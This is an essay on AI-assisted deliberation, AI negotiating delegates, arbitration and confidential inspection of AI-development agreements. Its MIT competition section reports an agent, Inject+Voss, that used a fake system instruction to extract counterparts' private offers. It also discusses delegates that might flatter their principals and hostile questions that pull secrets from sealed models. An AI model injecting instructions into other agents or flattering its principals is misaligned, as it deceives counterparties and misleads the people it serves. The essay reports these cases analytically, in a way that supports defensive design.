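Private submissions protect shy members and those who hold unpopular views. But people who never speak to each other have less chance to build the trust they may need to carry out the agreement. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human side of deliberation. In the Camden trial, several participants wanted to see each other during the audio-only discussions.

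Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with a group that had no mediator, and agreement in that group didn't rise. But those participants only read and rated each other's written opinions. The experiment therefore shows that mediation worked better than reading opinions, but it didn't test mediation against conversation.

AI can also support a conversation without replacing it. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in an online political argument an assistant that suggested rewordings of their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents speak, but neither changed their position on the policy.

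In a newer experiment, *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people reflected with an AI system before they met. The gap between the most extreme opinions in each group narrowed by 0.56 during the discussion, compared with 0.45 after a fixed reflection exercise and 0.37 in a third condition, so most of the convergence didn't depend on the AI system. Opinions moved in the same overall direction in all three conditions, which is some evidence that the AI system didn't steer them. For a team that has to work together afterwards, reflecting with an AI system and then meeting looks better than using a machine that keeps its members apart.

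### Fast facilitation for 3 to 300 people

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes a more ambitious tool, called fast facilitation. It would interview between 3 and 300 people, each at a convenient time, and then propose what the group should do next. The system would:

1. read background documents about the decision
2. hold a short private conversation with each person
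3. map the main considerations and the points of agreement and disagreement
4. do background research where it helps
5. work out whose input is most likely to change the picture
6. share a summary and ask key people for comments
7. propose a statement or next steps, and revise the proposal until it has broad support

With 300 people and ten minutes each, the interviews would take one human facilitator 50 hours. An AI system could hold them all at once. The research step might also catch some of the factual mistakes that the Habermas Machine would repeat. But step 5 gives the system a lot of influence, because it decides whose objections get a second hearing.

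Forethought considers the tool fairly feasible and points to Chord, an existing facilitation service, but it isn't sure that current models can map a discussion as it happens. The tool also has to be quicker and more pleasant than a normal meeting. Forethought suggests starting with a system that only prepares the agenda, since people may be uneasy about handing over a decision. It also suggests testing later versions in games with clear ways to win and fail.

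Another problem with large groups is that it's hard to check whether a statement reflects 1,000 opinions or includes some that the model invented. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the results in ten clusters of ten tables, and then combining those. People could inspect the statement at every level. But if each level followed a bare majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters could decide the outcome, only 216 of the 1,000 people. Random seating makes this very unlikely, and the machine looks for compromises instead of bare majorities, but the person who assigns the seats still shouldn't have a stake in the result.

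### What carries over to companies, governments and research groups

Participants in Tessler and colleagues' experiments spoke only for themselves. They had no secrets to protect and faced no consequences if the group chose badly.

A small research group comes closest to those conditions. Its members could use the machine to help choose next year's projects and ignore the statement it produced if they disliked it. Tessler and colleagues see universities and non-profits as some of the most practical places to start. A group could use the machine for half of its decisions and check three months later which decisions its members had carried out.

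Inside an AI company, an engineer who thinks a release is unsafe may be afraid to say so in writing. Anonymity helps less in a team of five, where a manager can often guess who wrote a statement. The company may also be able to read everything submitted to its own system. Secrecy also makes the machine's predictions less accurate. If the engineer knows about a failed safety test but can't mention it, the machine receives only an unexplained objection and may predict that a mild compromise will satisfy her.

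The Habermas Machine reduced division partly because people changed their minds, which a diplomat with instructions from a minister can't do on the spot. The machine might still find wording that every government's instructions allow. Tessler and colleagues call its use in international negotiations speculative and suggest that it might handle only the first phase.

The real-world trials so far have avoided these difficulties. Camden Council asked residents, not officials, to deliberate. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) recounts that OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI, but consulting the public is different from settling a dispute between the people in charge. At a conference in Oxford, 61 people used Polis, a program that maps agreement from votes on short statements. *Community Voices on AI*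 (Civic AI Conference, 2026) reports that 97% agreed that people should always be able to reach a real person in government services. The participants cast 551 votes on 20 statements, fewer than half of the 1,220 possible, and they weren't there to commit a company or a country to anything. None of these trials shows how an AI mediator would perform among people who must follow mandates and keep secrets.

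*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving the question to people without such mandates, through a global citizens' assembly on the speed of AI development that is independent of AI companies and national governments. An AI mediator could help such an assembly include many people and work across languages. But the assembly would still depend on companies and governments to follow its advice, and a statement that everyone endorses doesn't change what a company gains by racing. Changing that would require a deal that makes restraint worth more to each party.

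## Negotiation by AI delegates and neutral mediators

Forethought's design sketches would give AI much of the work of negotiating such a deal. Each party instructs an AI delegate to represent it. The delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator, a separate AI system that can receive each side's confidential information without passing it on. The parties, known as the principals, then approve or reject the result.

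### Two AI companies discuss slowing down

Suppose AI companies A and B are considering slowing development. A privately believes it is six months ahead. B has privately found a safety problem it can't yet fix, so it would welcome a pause. In open talks, B would hide this because A could use it to demand more in return.

Under Forethought's arrangement, each company can be frank with its own delegate. The delegate reads the company's documents and asks about anything unclear, such as whether a three-month delay to the next model would hurt more than a limit on computing power. The mediator hears from both sides and looks for a deal that both would like. The delegates take its proposal back to their companies and explain how hard it would be to get better terms.

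A mediator can help most when the parties can trade one issue for another. Suppose company A cares most about keeping the slowdown short (worth 60 points to A) and less about light inspection (20 points). Company B cares most about strict inspection (60) and less about a long slowdown (20). If they meet halfway on both issues, each gets 40 points. If they agree to a short slowdown with strict inspection, each gets 60. Negotiators who don't reveal their priorities can easily miss this trade. With more companies and issues, the possible combinations soon become too numerous to check by hand. Forethought suggests that AI could search them and work out what different coalitions would think of each.

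### Why private information blocks good deals

Even a mediator that never leaks a secret can't stop a company from lying to it. A simpler negotiation shows how much harm this does. Company A offers to delay its next model if company B pays it. The delay would cost A between $0 and $100 million and be worth between $0 and $100 million to B, with every amount equally likely. Each company knows only its own figure, so A has a reason to exaggerate its cost and B has a reason to understate the value.

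Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that without outside money, no rule for such a deal can do all of the following:

- make honesty each side's best policy if the other side is honest
- ensure that neither side expects to lose by taking part
- produce a deal whenever the delay is worth more to B than it costs A, and only then

The theorem applies when the two figures are independent and each could fall anywhere in its own range, with the two ranges overlapping. It covers every form of bargaining, because a mediator could always ask both sides for their figures and then carry out the strategies they would have used.

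An outside subsidy can remove both sides' incentive to lie. Suppose B pays only A's reported cost, while A receives B's full reported value. Neither side's report affects its own price, so neither gains by lying. But if the delay costs A $30 million and is worth $70 million to B, then B pays $30 million, A receives $70 million, and an outside party has to supply the other $40 million. This shortfall always equals the total gain from the deal. It averages about $16.7 million per negotiation, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy is enough.

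Without a subsidy, the best workable rule makes a deal only when B's value exceeds A's cost by at least a quarter of the range, here $25 million. On a scale from 0 to 1, a gap of size *g* between the two figures has probability density 1 − *g*. The average gain under this rule is therefore

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64,

compared with 1/6 if every worthwhile deal went through. The ratio is 27/32, or about 84%.

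| Rule | Worthwhile deals made | Possible gain secured |
|---|---|---|
| Deal whenever B's value exceeds A's cost (needs a subsidy) | 100% | 100% |
| Deal when it exceeds A's cost by at least $25 million | 56% | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50 million that each side accepts or refuses | 50% | 75% |

A simple game achieves the 84%. Both companies name a price at the same time, and if B's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, A asks for two thirds of its cost plus $25 million, and B offers two thirds of its value plus $8.3 million. If the delay costs A $40 million and is worth $60 million to B, A asks for $51.7 million and B offers $48.3 million. They don't trade, even though a deal would have gained them a combined $20 million and neither company made a mistake.

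In this example, the best possible mediator secures only 9 percentage points more than a fixed price would (last row of the table).

### What a better mediator can and cannot fix

The theorem already assumes that the mediator hears each side in confidence, so better security can't raise the 84% figure, but it can help companies get closer to it, because a company that fears a leak will tell the mediator nothing useful. A good mediator can also save time and find trades across issues.

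Doing better than this limit requires changing the conditions of the negotiation. A government or funder could pay the subsidy. A mediator that could check A's accounts would leave A less room to exaggerate its costs. Better forecasts might also narrow the range of possible costs to A and the range of possible values to B. If everybody knows that the delay costs A at most $40 million and is worth at least $60 million to B, both sides always gain at a price of $50 million.

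*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites research in which trade in ordinary markets approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. But a slower pace of AI development is a public good, because it also benefits companies that contribute nothing to it, and Myerson and Satterthwaite mention a similar impossibility result for such goods.

The 84% figure comes from one example and isn't a forecast for real companies. The values that two AI companies put on a slowdown probably aren't independent, since both depend on how dangerous AI is. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator. It hopes to design systems in which lying rarely helps a party, helps only a little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to recognise.

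### The MIT competition

In February 2025, researchers at MIT held a tournament for AI negotiators, described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). The 278 participants, from over 40 countries, designed agents by writing instructions for a language model, and the agents took part in 180,098 negotiations with one another. The designers practised on the sale of a used lamp. In the final round, the agents bargained over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. They earned credit for their own gains, the total value of the deal to both sides, the impression they left on the other agent, and speed.

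Agents instructed to be warm and friendly did better overall, mainly because they reached more deals. Among completed deals, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was instructed to use ruthless tactics. Other agents routinely walked away from it. If failed talks mean that two AI companies keep racing, a delegate that accepts slightly worse terms may serve its company better than one that risks no deal.

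The designers chose their instructions freely, so the warm ones may also have been better written in other ways. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Aggression can also succeed in other games. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, compared people, language models and agents that calculate probabilities. The probability-calculating agents earned the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals.

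The overall winner of the MIT competition, NegoMate, reasoned through its aims, the importance of each issue and its walk-away point before each of its nearly 400 negotiations. Few people would prepare like this every time, even though they know they should.

Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, cheated by sending the other agent a fake system instruction to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, with a promise that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answer. It then used the answer to bargain and became one of the best agents at claiming value, though its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 12% for satisfaction. A similar message could get B's delegate to reveal the information the neutral mediator was supposed to protect.

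The competition had no mediator, and each negotiation stood alone. Two AI companies would meet again and remember who had tricked whom.

### Weaker delegates

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test with real belongings. In December 2025, Claude models interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them without asking for approval. In the version whose deals were honored, the models made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

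In two parallel versions, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

Most people with the weaker delegate did not notice their disadvantage. Of 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. Random choices would favor Opus at least this strongly about 17% of the time.

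Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba to run 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer had private information about demand. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time, but some agreements lost money for one side. The weakest group of models accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

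The model's maker also affected how the buyer and seller split the gain. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got 40% of the gain on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Stronger models didn't always do better against other makers' models. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% of the gain as a seller. AI companies would probably want to use their own models as delegates, so these differences could favor one side even before anyone chose a strategy.

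The best AI delegates already compare well with trained people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) paired business students with each other, and AI models with each other, to negotiate a job offer with several terms, and measured how much of the greatest possible joint gain each pair achieved.

| Negotiators | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| Student pairs | 87.4% | – |
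| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

The harness tracked what the other side seemed to want and planned each round. It helped weaker models most, so a small research group might not need the most expensive model.

Models that score well can still bargain in odd ways. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), models tended to concede more when they held the stronger position. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that opening offers strongly influenced the final terms, and that models could work out what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use this to get a better deal. A mediator that compares both sides' priorities directly might avoid this problem, but none of these experiments included one.

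### Telling a delegate what to want

One Anthropic employee's delegate, working from an interview of less than ten minutes, bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. It had understood his taste but not his needs. A company is harder to interview than a person because its safety team, investors and board may want different deals. A delegate that learns from internal documents could represent whichever department writes the most.

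Principals also have to decide how stubborn their delegate should be. Liang and Xu told each model how patient to be, and these settings accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that their design could explain. A company can easily choose such a setting. If A and B both tell their delegates to act as though they could wait forever, the talks may drag on while both keep racing. The models in the experiment took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and lost 21 to 34% of the possible gain to delay.

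Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect in Project Deal. The two results may be compatible, because Liang and Xu gave each side a specific number for the other's patience, whereas the employees in Project Deal mostly described a negotiating style. Forethought worries about a more dangerous form of stubbornness, in which parties use AI to make binding threats and race to extort one another.

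### Delegates that flatter their principals

According to Forethought, getting an AI system to serve its principal's real interests instead of pleasing the principal in the moment is an unsolved problem. A delegate could flatter A's chief executive by calling a mediocre deal a triumph. Some employees in Project Deal didn't notice their losses, which suggests that a principal's approval is a weak safeguard even without flattery.

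A second AI system could argue against the deal before the company decides. For contracts with a clear cash value, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that neither side loses money, which would catch the worst mistakes of weak models. The value of a three-month delay to a company is harder to calculate, and its value to everyone else is harder still.

### Keeping secrets from the other side

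Delegates that exchange only numbers can't send each other hidden instructions. But Liang and Xu found that removing conversation also changes who gains. With GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. A company can also withhold its walk-away point from its delegate so that the delegate can't reveal it, but the delegate would then have to consult the company much more often.

Even a mediator that discloses nothing except the deal it proposes can reveal a secret through that deal. In the pricing game, suppose the delay costs A $30 million, so A asks for $45 million. The mediator announces a price of $50 million. Since this is the average of the two bids, A knows that B offered $55 million, and can infer from B's equilibrium strategy that the delay is worth $70 million to B. If A may reject the deal and reopen the talks, it can demand $65 million. The right to reject a proposal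 protects each company from its own delegate, but it weakens the other company's reasons to be honest. One remedy is to make rejection end the talks for a fixed period.

### Authority to make a binding deal

Anthropic let its agents close deals alone but warned that this isn't how people should use such agents in the real world. It added that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet. A company could authorize its delegate to accept only certain terms, such as any delay of up to one month, and leave all other decisions to the board. Competition law may also restrict what rivals can agree to.

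Governments face more obstacles to delegating negotiations to AI. A treaty usually needs approval from several ministries and perhaps a parliament, and foreign intelligence services would have strong reasons to attack an AI mediator. Forethought thinks the security that high-stakes negotiations need isn't possible today, and expects diplomacy to adopt these tools more slowly than business. It recommends starting with low-stakes decisions, such as the temperature of an office.

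Peace mediators could test an AI mediator without handing it any authority. They could give it the papers from a past negotiation and compare its proposals with the agreement that the parties eventually signed. Its training data might include the outcome, as sometimes happens with AI forecasters, so unpublished negotiations would make a better test. This test could show whether the AI finds deals that people overlooked, but not whether hostile governments would trust it with their secrets.

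### Matching people who should work together

Forethought proposes background networking to help potential negotiating partners find each other. An AI assistant would learn what each person wants and can offer, and search a semi-private register for promising contacts. It would reveal just enough about a match for both people to decide whether to talk.

Project Deal is encouraging here because its agents had to find buyers and sellers among more than 500 listings. One agent offered a day with its owner's dog, another accepted, and the visit took place. Finding a research partner is harder. A field of 1,000 people contains 499,500 possible pairs. If, hypothetically, 100 of these pairs ought to meet, and the system finds 90 of them but also suggests 1% of the others, each person gets about ten introductions on average, and at most 180 people get a useful one. The introductions may still be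 worthwhile if they stop two groups from spending a year on the same pandemic study.

Forethought suggests building the first version for one community, perhaps as an addition to an existing online forum. The existential-risk field would suit this, since it already has the Effective Altruism Forum. But a register that shows who works on dangerous viruses could help someone looking for that knowledge. If the register is completely private, criminals could use it to find each other, and Forethought isn't sure how best to resolve this conflict.

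### AI arbitration

After A and B sign their agreement, they may disagree about what it means. Suppose it forbids new training runs for six months, and A calls its latest run a minor update. Under Forethought's design, A and B would have confirmed an AI arbitrator's interpretation of the contract before signing. The arbitrator would now collect records, interview both sides, consider the dispute from several viewpoints and give a decision with reasons. It could release or withhold money that they had deposited. The loser could pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or a larger fee to involve people, and could ultimately go to court.

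Cheap arbitration makes smaller deals possible. A 10% chance of a $2 million dispute adds $200,000 to the expected cost of an agreement, which would rule out a joint project that gains two research groups $150,000. If a dispute costs $20,000 instead, the added cost falls to $2,000. For A and B, speed matters more than cost, because a ruling that takes a year comes too late to enforce a six-month slowdown.

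Forethought thinks language models can already do basic versions of most of these steps, but not with the judgement or provable neutrality that a serious dispute requires. Courts would also have to recognise an AI arbitrator's decisions, unless the contract enforced itself. Forethought suggests building trust by giving an AI arbitrator the evidence from real cases while human arbitrators still make the decisions.

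AI arbitrators still have particular trouble with conflicting evidence about physical events. If A says its computers were idle and B says they were training a new model, the arbitrator needs a reliable way to check what the computers were doing.

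## Confidential inspection of agreements by AI

If two AI companies agreed to stop new training runs for six months, each would want proof that the other had stopped. Company B could ask to send engineers into company A's data centres, but they would also see how A builds its models, so A would refuse and the deal would fail even though both sides wanted it. Forethought thinks many agreements can't be made because they are too hard to monitor. It proposes an AI inspector that would read one side's private records, answer only the questions both sides had agreed on, and keep nothing.

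### How good an inspector has to be

An inspector can miss some violations and still do its job, as long as cheating is a bad bet. Suppose a cheat gains *G* if nobody finds out and loses *L* if the inspector does. If the chance of detection is *d*, cheating pays while

(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*

Honesty therefore becomes the better choice once *d* exceeds *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). These invented figures show how much the answer depends on the stakes:

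| Gain from a secret training run | Loss if the inspector finds it | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $300 million | 40% |
| $200 million | $1.8 billion | 10% |
| $2 billion | $300 million | 87% |

A heavier penalty can make up for a weak inspector. But if a secret run could put a company far ahead of its rivals, as in the last row, even a good inspector may not be enough.

Repeated inspections help. An inspector with a 10% chance of finding the run each month has a 47% chance of finding it within six months, which is enough in the first row. This assumes that the inspections are independent. If A has hidden the run somewhere the inspector never checks, more visits don't improve the chance of finding it.

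The condition also assumes that a party that cheats loses its gain if the inspector finds out. But A might keep the model it trained, in which case it benefits from cheating whenever *G* > *dL*, and the detection probability needed in the first row rises from 40% to 67%. Early detection is therefore more useful than certain detection after the run has finished.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because honest parties are punished too. If the inspector wrongly accuses an honest company 10% of the time, that company loses 0.1*L* on average, and the detection rate needed in the first row rises to 46%.

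### What the inspector would do

Forethought's design has five steps:

1. A and B choose an inspector and agree on its questions, such as whether A has started a training run above a certain size since 1 March.
2. A opens its records, which might include chip logs, electricity bills and staff messages.
3. The inspector weighs the evidence for each possible answer and asks A for anything that seems important but is missing.
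4. It writes a report that answers the questions and describes how good its access was, including any sign that A tried to distort the result.
5. A and B both receive the report, and the inspector's servers delete A's data.

The description of access matters as much as the answers. "No forbidden run found" means little if A withheld half of its logs.

The questions also need a limit, because several answers together can reveal a secret that one answer would not. Suppose B wants to learn A's secret training budget, which is somewhere between $0 and $1 billion. If B may ask whether it is above $500 million, then whether it is above the middle of the remaining range, and so on, ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find the budget to within $1 million. A and B should therefore fix the whole list of questions in advance.

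Forethought thinks the most useful versions will be technically difficult to build because they must be very reliable. It tentatively suggests that early versions might handle legal and financial audits, or show that a product comes from ethical suppliers without naming them. More ambitious versions might include robots that visit the inspected organization's offices and interview its employees.

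The inspector is one form of structured transparency, and Forethought also sketches a form for public institutions. An agency would put its operating records into a sealed system, where AI would compare them with the agency's public statements and flag contradictions. Forethought suggests this might prevent scandals like the one over the British Post Office's Horizon computer system, which led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Developers could already try such a system on internal documents made public in old cases, such as the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron.

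### Secure enclaves and attestation

B has to know that the inspector is the program both agreed on, and A has to know that nobody can copy its data. A secure enclave can help with both. It is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data encrypted and isolated from all other software, including software the computer's owner controls. Large cloud companies already rent out secure enclaves.

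Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, explain how an enclave proves what it is running, a process called remote attestation. B sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The enclave calculates a hash of its program, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the program. It then signs both with a secret key that the manufacturer has locked into the hardware:

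attestation = Sign(secret key; Hash(program), nonce)

B checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. The nonce stops A from sending an old attestation made when A was running the agreed program.

Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Two American companies may accept that, but a Chinese ministry might hesitate to rely on a key that an American chipmaker installed, and an American ministry would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Attackers outside an enclave can also sometimes learn its secrets by measuring its response time or power use. Duddu and He block one such leak by making every answer take the same time, but their study does not cover attacks on the enclave hardware itself.

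Attestation proves that a certain program ran. It doesn't prove that the program has good judgement or that A's records are genuine.

### Why cryptography alone isn't enough

A and B can answer some questions with cryptography instead of an enclave. A zero-knowledge proof lets A prove a statement without revealing anything else, and multi-party computation lets A and B calculate a result from figures that each keeps private. Both methods have mathematical proofs of security. But somebody has to write the question as an exact calculation, and nobody can do that for a question like "Do these emails suggest that A is hiding a project?"

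In principle, A and B could run a whole language model under encryption. Duddu and He cite one system that needs about five minutes per token (a word or part of one), so a 500-token report would take almost 42 hours. Running a model in an enclave adds less than 7% overhead, according to the benchmarks they cite.

| | Cryptographic proof | Language model in an enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable questions | Exact calculations | Questions that need reading and judgement |
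| What both sides must trust | Mathematics, and sometimes that certain parties don't collude | The chip's maker and the model |
| Speed with a language model | Minutes per token | Close to normal |
| Guarantee that secrets stay secret | Proof | Tests |

A zero-knowledge proof and a model in an enclave can be used together. The proof could show that A's electricity bills total less than an agreed limit, and the model could read the emails.

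### From a proposal to a prototype

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes running a language model in a sealed environment. Both sides agree on the model, its exact instructions, what it may read and what it may answer. The model must retain nothing between uses. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely. The model reads the company's code, and the system releases only YES or NO.

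Several research groups working on existential risk could also submit their lists of current projects to an AI that tells them only whether the projects overlap. Two groups that study dangerous viruses could then avoid doing the same work without telling each other what it is.

The proposal came with only one small test. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, an old Google model, to check in a thousand puzzles whether a network was coloured with three colours so that no two connected points had the same colour. The model was right 35% of the time. When it called a colouring correct, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the correct colourings. These figures imply that about 73% of the colourings were correct, so a program that always answered YES would have been right about twice as often. The model did better at writing code that checked the colouring. This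 suggests that an AI inspector should use ordinary programs for exact checks and its own judgement only for the rest.

In September 2026, Duddu and He described a working prototype built with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Even with the enclave, anyone who could question a model could get it to repeat what it had read, so they trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checked every answer and rewrote any that revealed a secret. The table shows how often a model's answers to questions about one party's document revealed protected details, including in paraphrase.

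| Model | Hostile questions, no defences | With defences | Indirect questions, no defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 100% | 3% | 64% | 2% |
| gemma-2-9b | 100% | 1% | 49% | 5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 2% | 66% | 3% |

This is a large improvement, though 3% is still a lot for an inspector that answers many questions. If each hostile question has an independent 3% chance of extracting a secret, 50 questions have a 78% chance of extracting at least one. The defences also increased the time per answer from 2 or 3 seconds to about 11, or about 40 if the answer needed rewriting.

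The prototype is far from ready to inspect arms agreements. It answered questions about encyclopedia-style passages. Its method of searching a database without revealing which records mattered becomes too slow above about 100,000 records, far fewer than a large AI company would have. The owner of the data also decides beforehand which details are secret. In an inspection, A could mark evidence of its own cheating as secret, so A and B would need to agree on what the inspector may hide.

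### Letting an AI read a secret and forget it

Some agreements are never made because one side would have to reveal a secret to show that it has something to offer. Suppose B has invented a way to make AI models safer. A won't pay for it without seeing it, but once A has seen it, A can use it without paying.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an inventor and a buyer each have an AI delegate negotiate for them inside a secure enclave. The inventor's delegate shows the invention to the buyer's delegate. If they agree on a price, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the inventor. If they don't, the enclave deletes everything, whereas human negotiators couldn't choose to forget what they had seen.

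Stephenson and colleagues tested the idea only in a mathematical model. In it, an inventor who can earn a fraction α of an invention's value working alone gets (1 + α) ÷ 2 of that value when the delegates split the gain evenly. Suppose B's invention is worth $10 million with A's help and B could earn $4 million from it working alone. B then gets $7 million and A gets $3 million. Without the enclave, B keeps the secret and earns $4 million, and A gets nothing.

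The company that runs the enclave might steal the secret, so the deterrence condition applies to it as well. If a theft has a 50% chance of being detected and detection would cost the company $1 billion, the enclave can safely hold secrets worth up to $1 billion. At an 80% chance of detection, the limit rises to $4 billion. A government that wants the plans of an advanced AI system may value them at far more and fear no penalty. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among several providers so that no single provider can read it.

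The delegates also have to recognise when they are safe. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models act as inventors' delegates and talk to a possible investor. Another model scored how much of the invention each delegate revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

| What the delegate learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.30 |
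| It was in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It was in an enclave, and the attestation passed | 0.47 |
| It was in an enclave, but the attestation failed | 0.09 |

All ten models became more careful after a failed attestation. After a successful one, seven became more open and three became less open. Merely telling the models they were in an enclave raised disclosure by almost half on average, so a dishonest party might get much more information just by lying to the other side's delegate.

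The conversations did not take place in a real enclave, and the attestations were simulated, but the models could not detect this. Bottazzi and Park also tried private negotiation in the strategy game *Diplomacy*. They expected more alliances, but the AI players formed fewer and weaker ones. An enclave can remove the risk of private talks, but that doesn't help much if the delegates still don't hold them.

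### Summaries of private AI use

AI companies already use AI to study private data without employees reading it. Anthropic's Clio tool summarises how people use its Claude models. One model notes the topic of each conversation and leaves out personal details. The program then groups similar conversations and discards small groups. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the tool on almost 20,000 invented conversations, and it put 94% of them in the right category. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

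Anthropic has also used Clio to find and ban a network of automated accounts that was producing spam. It would not have found the network by looking at any single conversation. An AI company could use the same method to look for groups of users who share an interest in dangerous viruses.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, design their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. Each institution received results from about 250,000 conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. Anthropic checked how the researchers described its methods and asked for some corrections, but left the conclusions to them. This is a modest form of outside inspection, in which the company runs the tool to answer questions that outsiders choose.

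*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an attacker could extract private details from a local copy of Clio despite its layers of protection. Anthropic's audit of the pilot found no way to identify users, but Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker.

Google has deployed a system with a stronger guarantee. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a model inside an enclave sorts transcripts from a voice-recording app by topic. Only the totals leave the enclave, with random noise added to hide any single person's contribution, a guarantee called differential privacy. Outsiders can read the code and check that the enclave runs it. *Differentially Private Insights into AI Use* (Liu, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) presents Urania, a research system that summarises chatbot conversations with the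 same kind of guarantee.

Differential privacy adds noise to results, which works for statistics about many people, but an arms inspector often has to find a single event. The parameter ε limits how much one person's data can affect the result, and Google's published example uses ε = 1. In the strictest form of the guarantee, a test with a 5% false alarm rate can then detect one person's contribution at most *e* × 5%, or about 14%, of the time. If one forbidden training run had the same protection, the inspector would fall well short of the 40% detection rate needed in the first deterrence example. Inspectors will therefore have to rely on enclaves and tightly limited answers instead of noise.

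### Checking limits on AI training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides the inspection of large AI projects into checking that the computing a country declares follows the rules and checking that the country has no undeclared computing. An AI inspector is much better suited to the first task. It can read the logs of a known data centre, and some AI chips have security features that might let them keep records for confidential analysis. But reading records will not reveal a data centre that appears in none of them.

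A party that cheats will do so where it is least likely to be caught. Suppose an inspector would catch 90% of forbidden runs in declared data centres and 20% of those in hidden ones. The *d* in the deterrence condition is then close to 20%, because A will use a hidden data centre if it can afford to. Better AI for reading logs wouldn't raise that figure, but satellite images, chip sales records and tips from employees might.

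*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends six overlapping layers of checks, including devices that monitor AI chips from the outside. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal technical methods don't work yet. They think governments could often replace these methods with more access, such as physical inspections of data centres. That access could again expose secrets, but a government that badly wants an agreement may accept some exposure.

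### What companies and governments had agreed by late 2026

If companies could check on one another, they could more easily resist the pressure that their employees described in the July statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The legal speed limits that Amodei proposed would also need someone to check compliance, but neither the statement nor the proposal gives anyone access to company records.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. METR will see much of this material and publish its own conclusions. *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, reports that six METR employees will get access, but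 not to user data, legal material or the design of the models. Anthropic can ask METR to redact information in agreed categories, but can't forbid publication.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside groups, including METR and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised in September.

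The level of access matters because a test of the finished model comes late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before release, and that the risk also depends on how well the company monitors the model. An inspector checking a training pause would need to see the same internal work.

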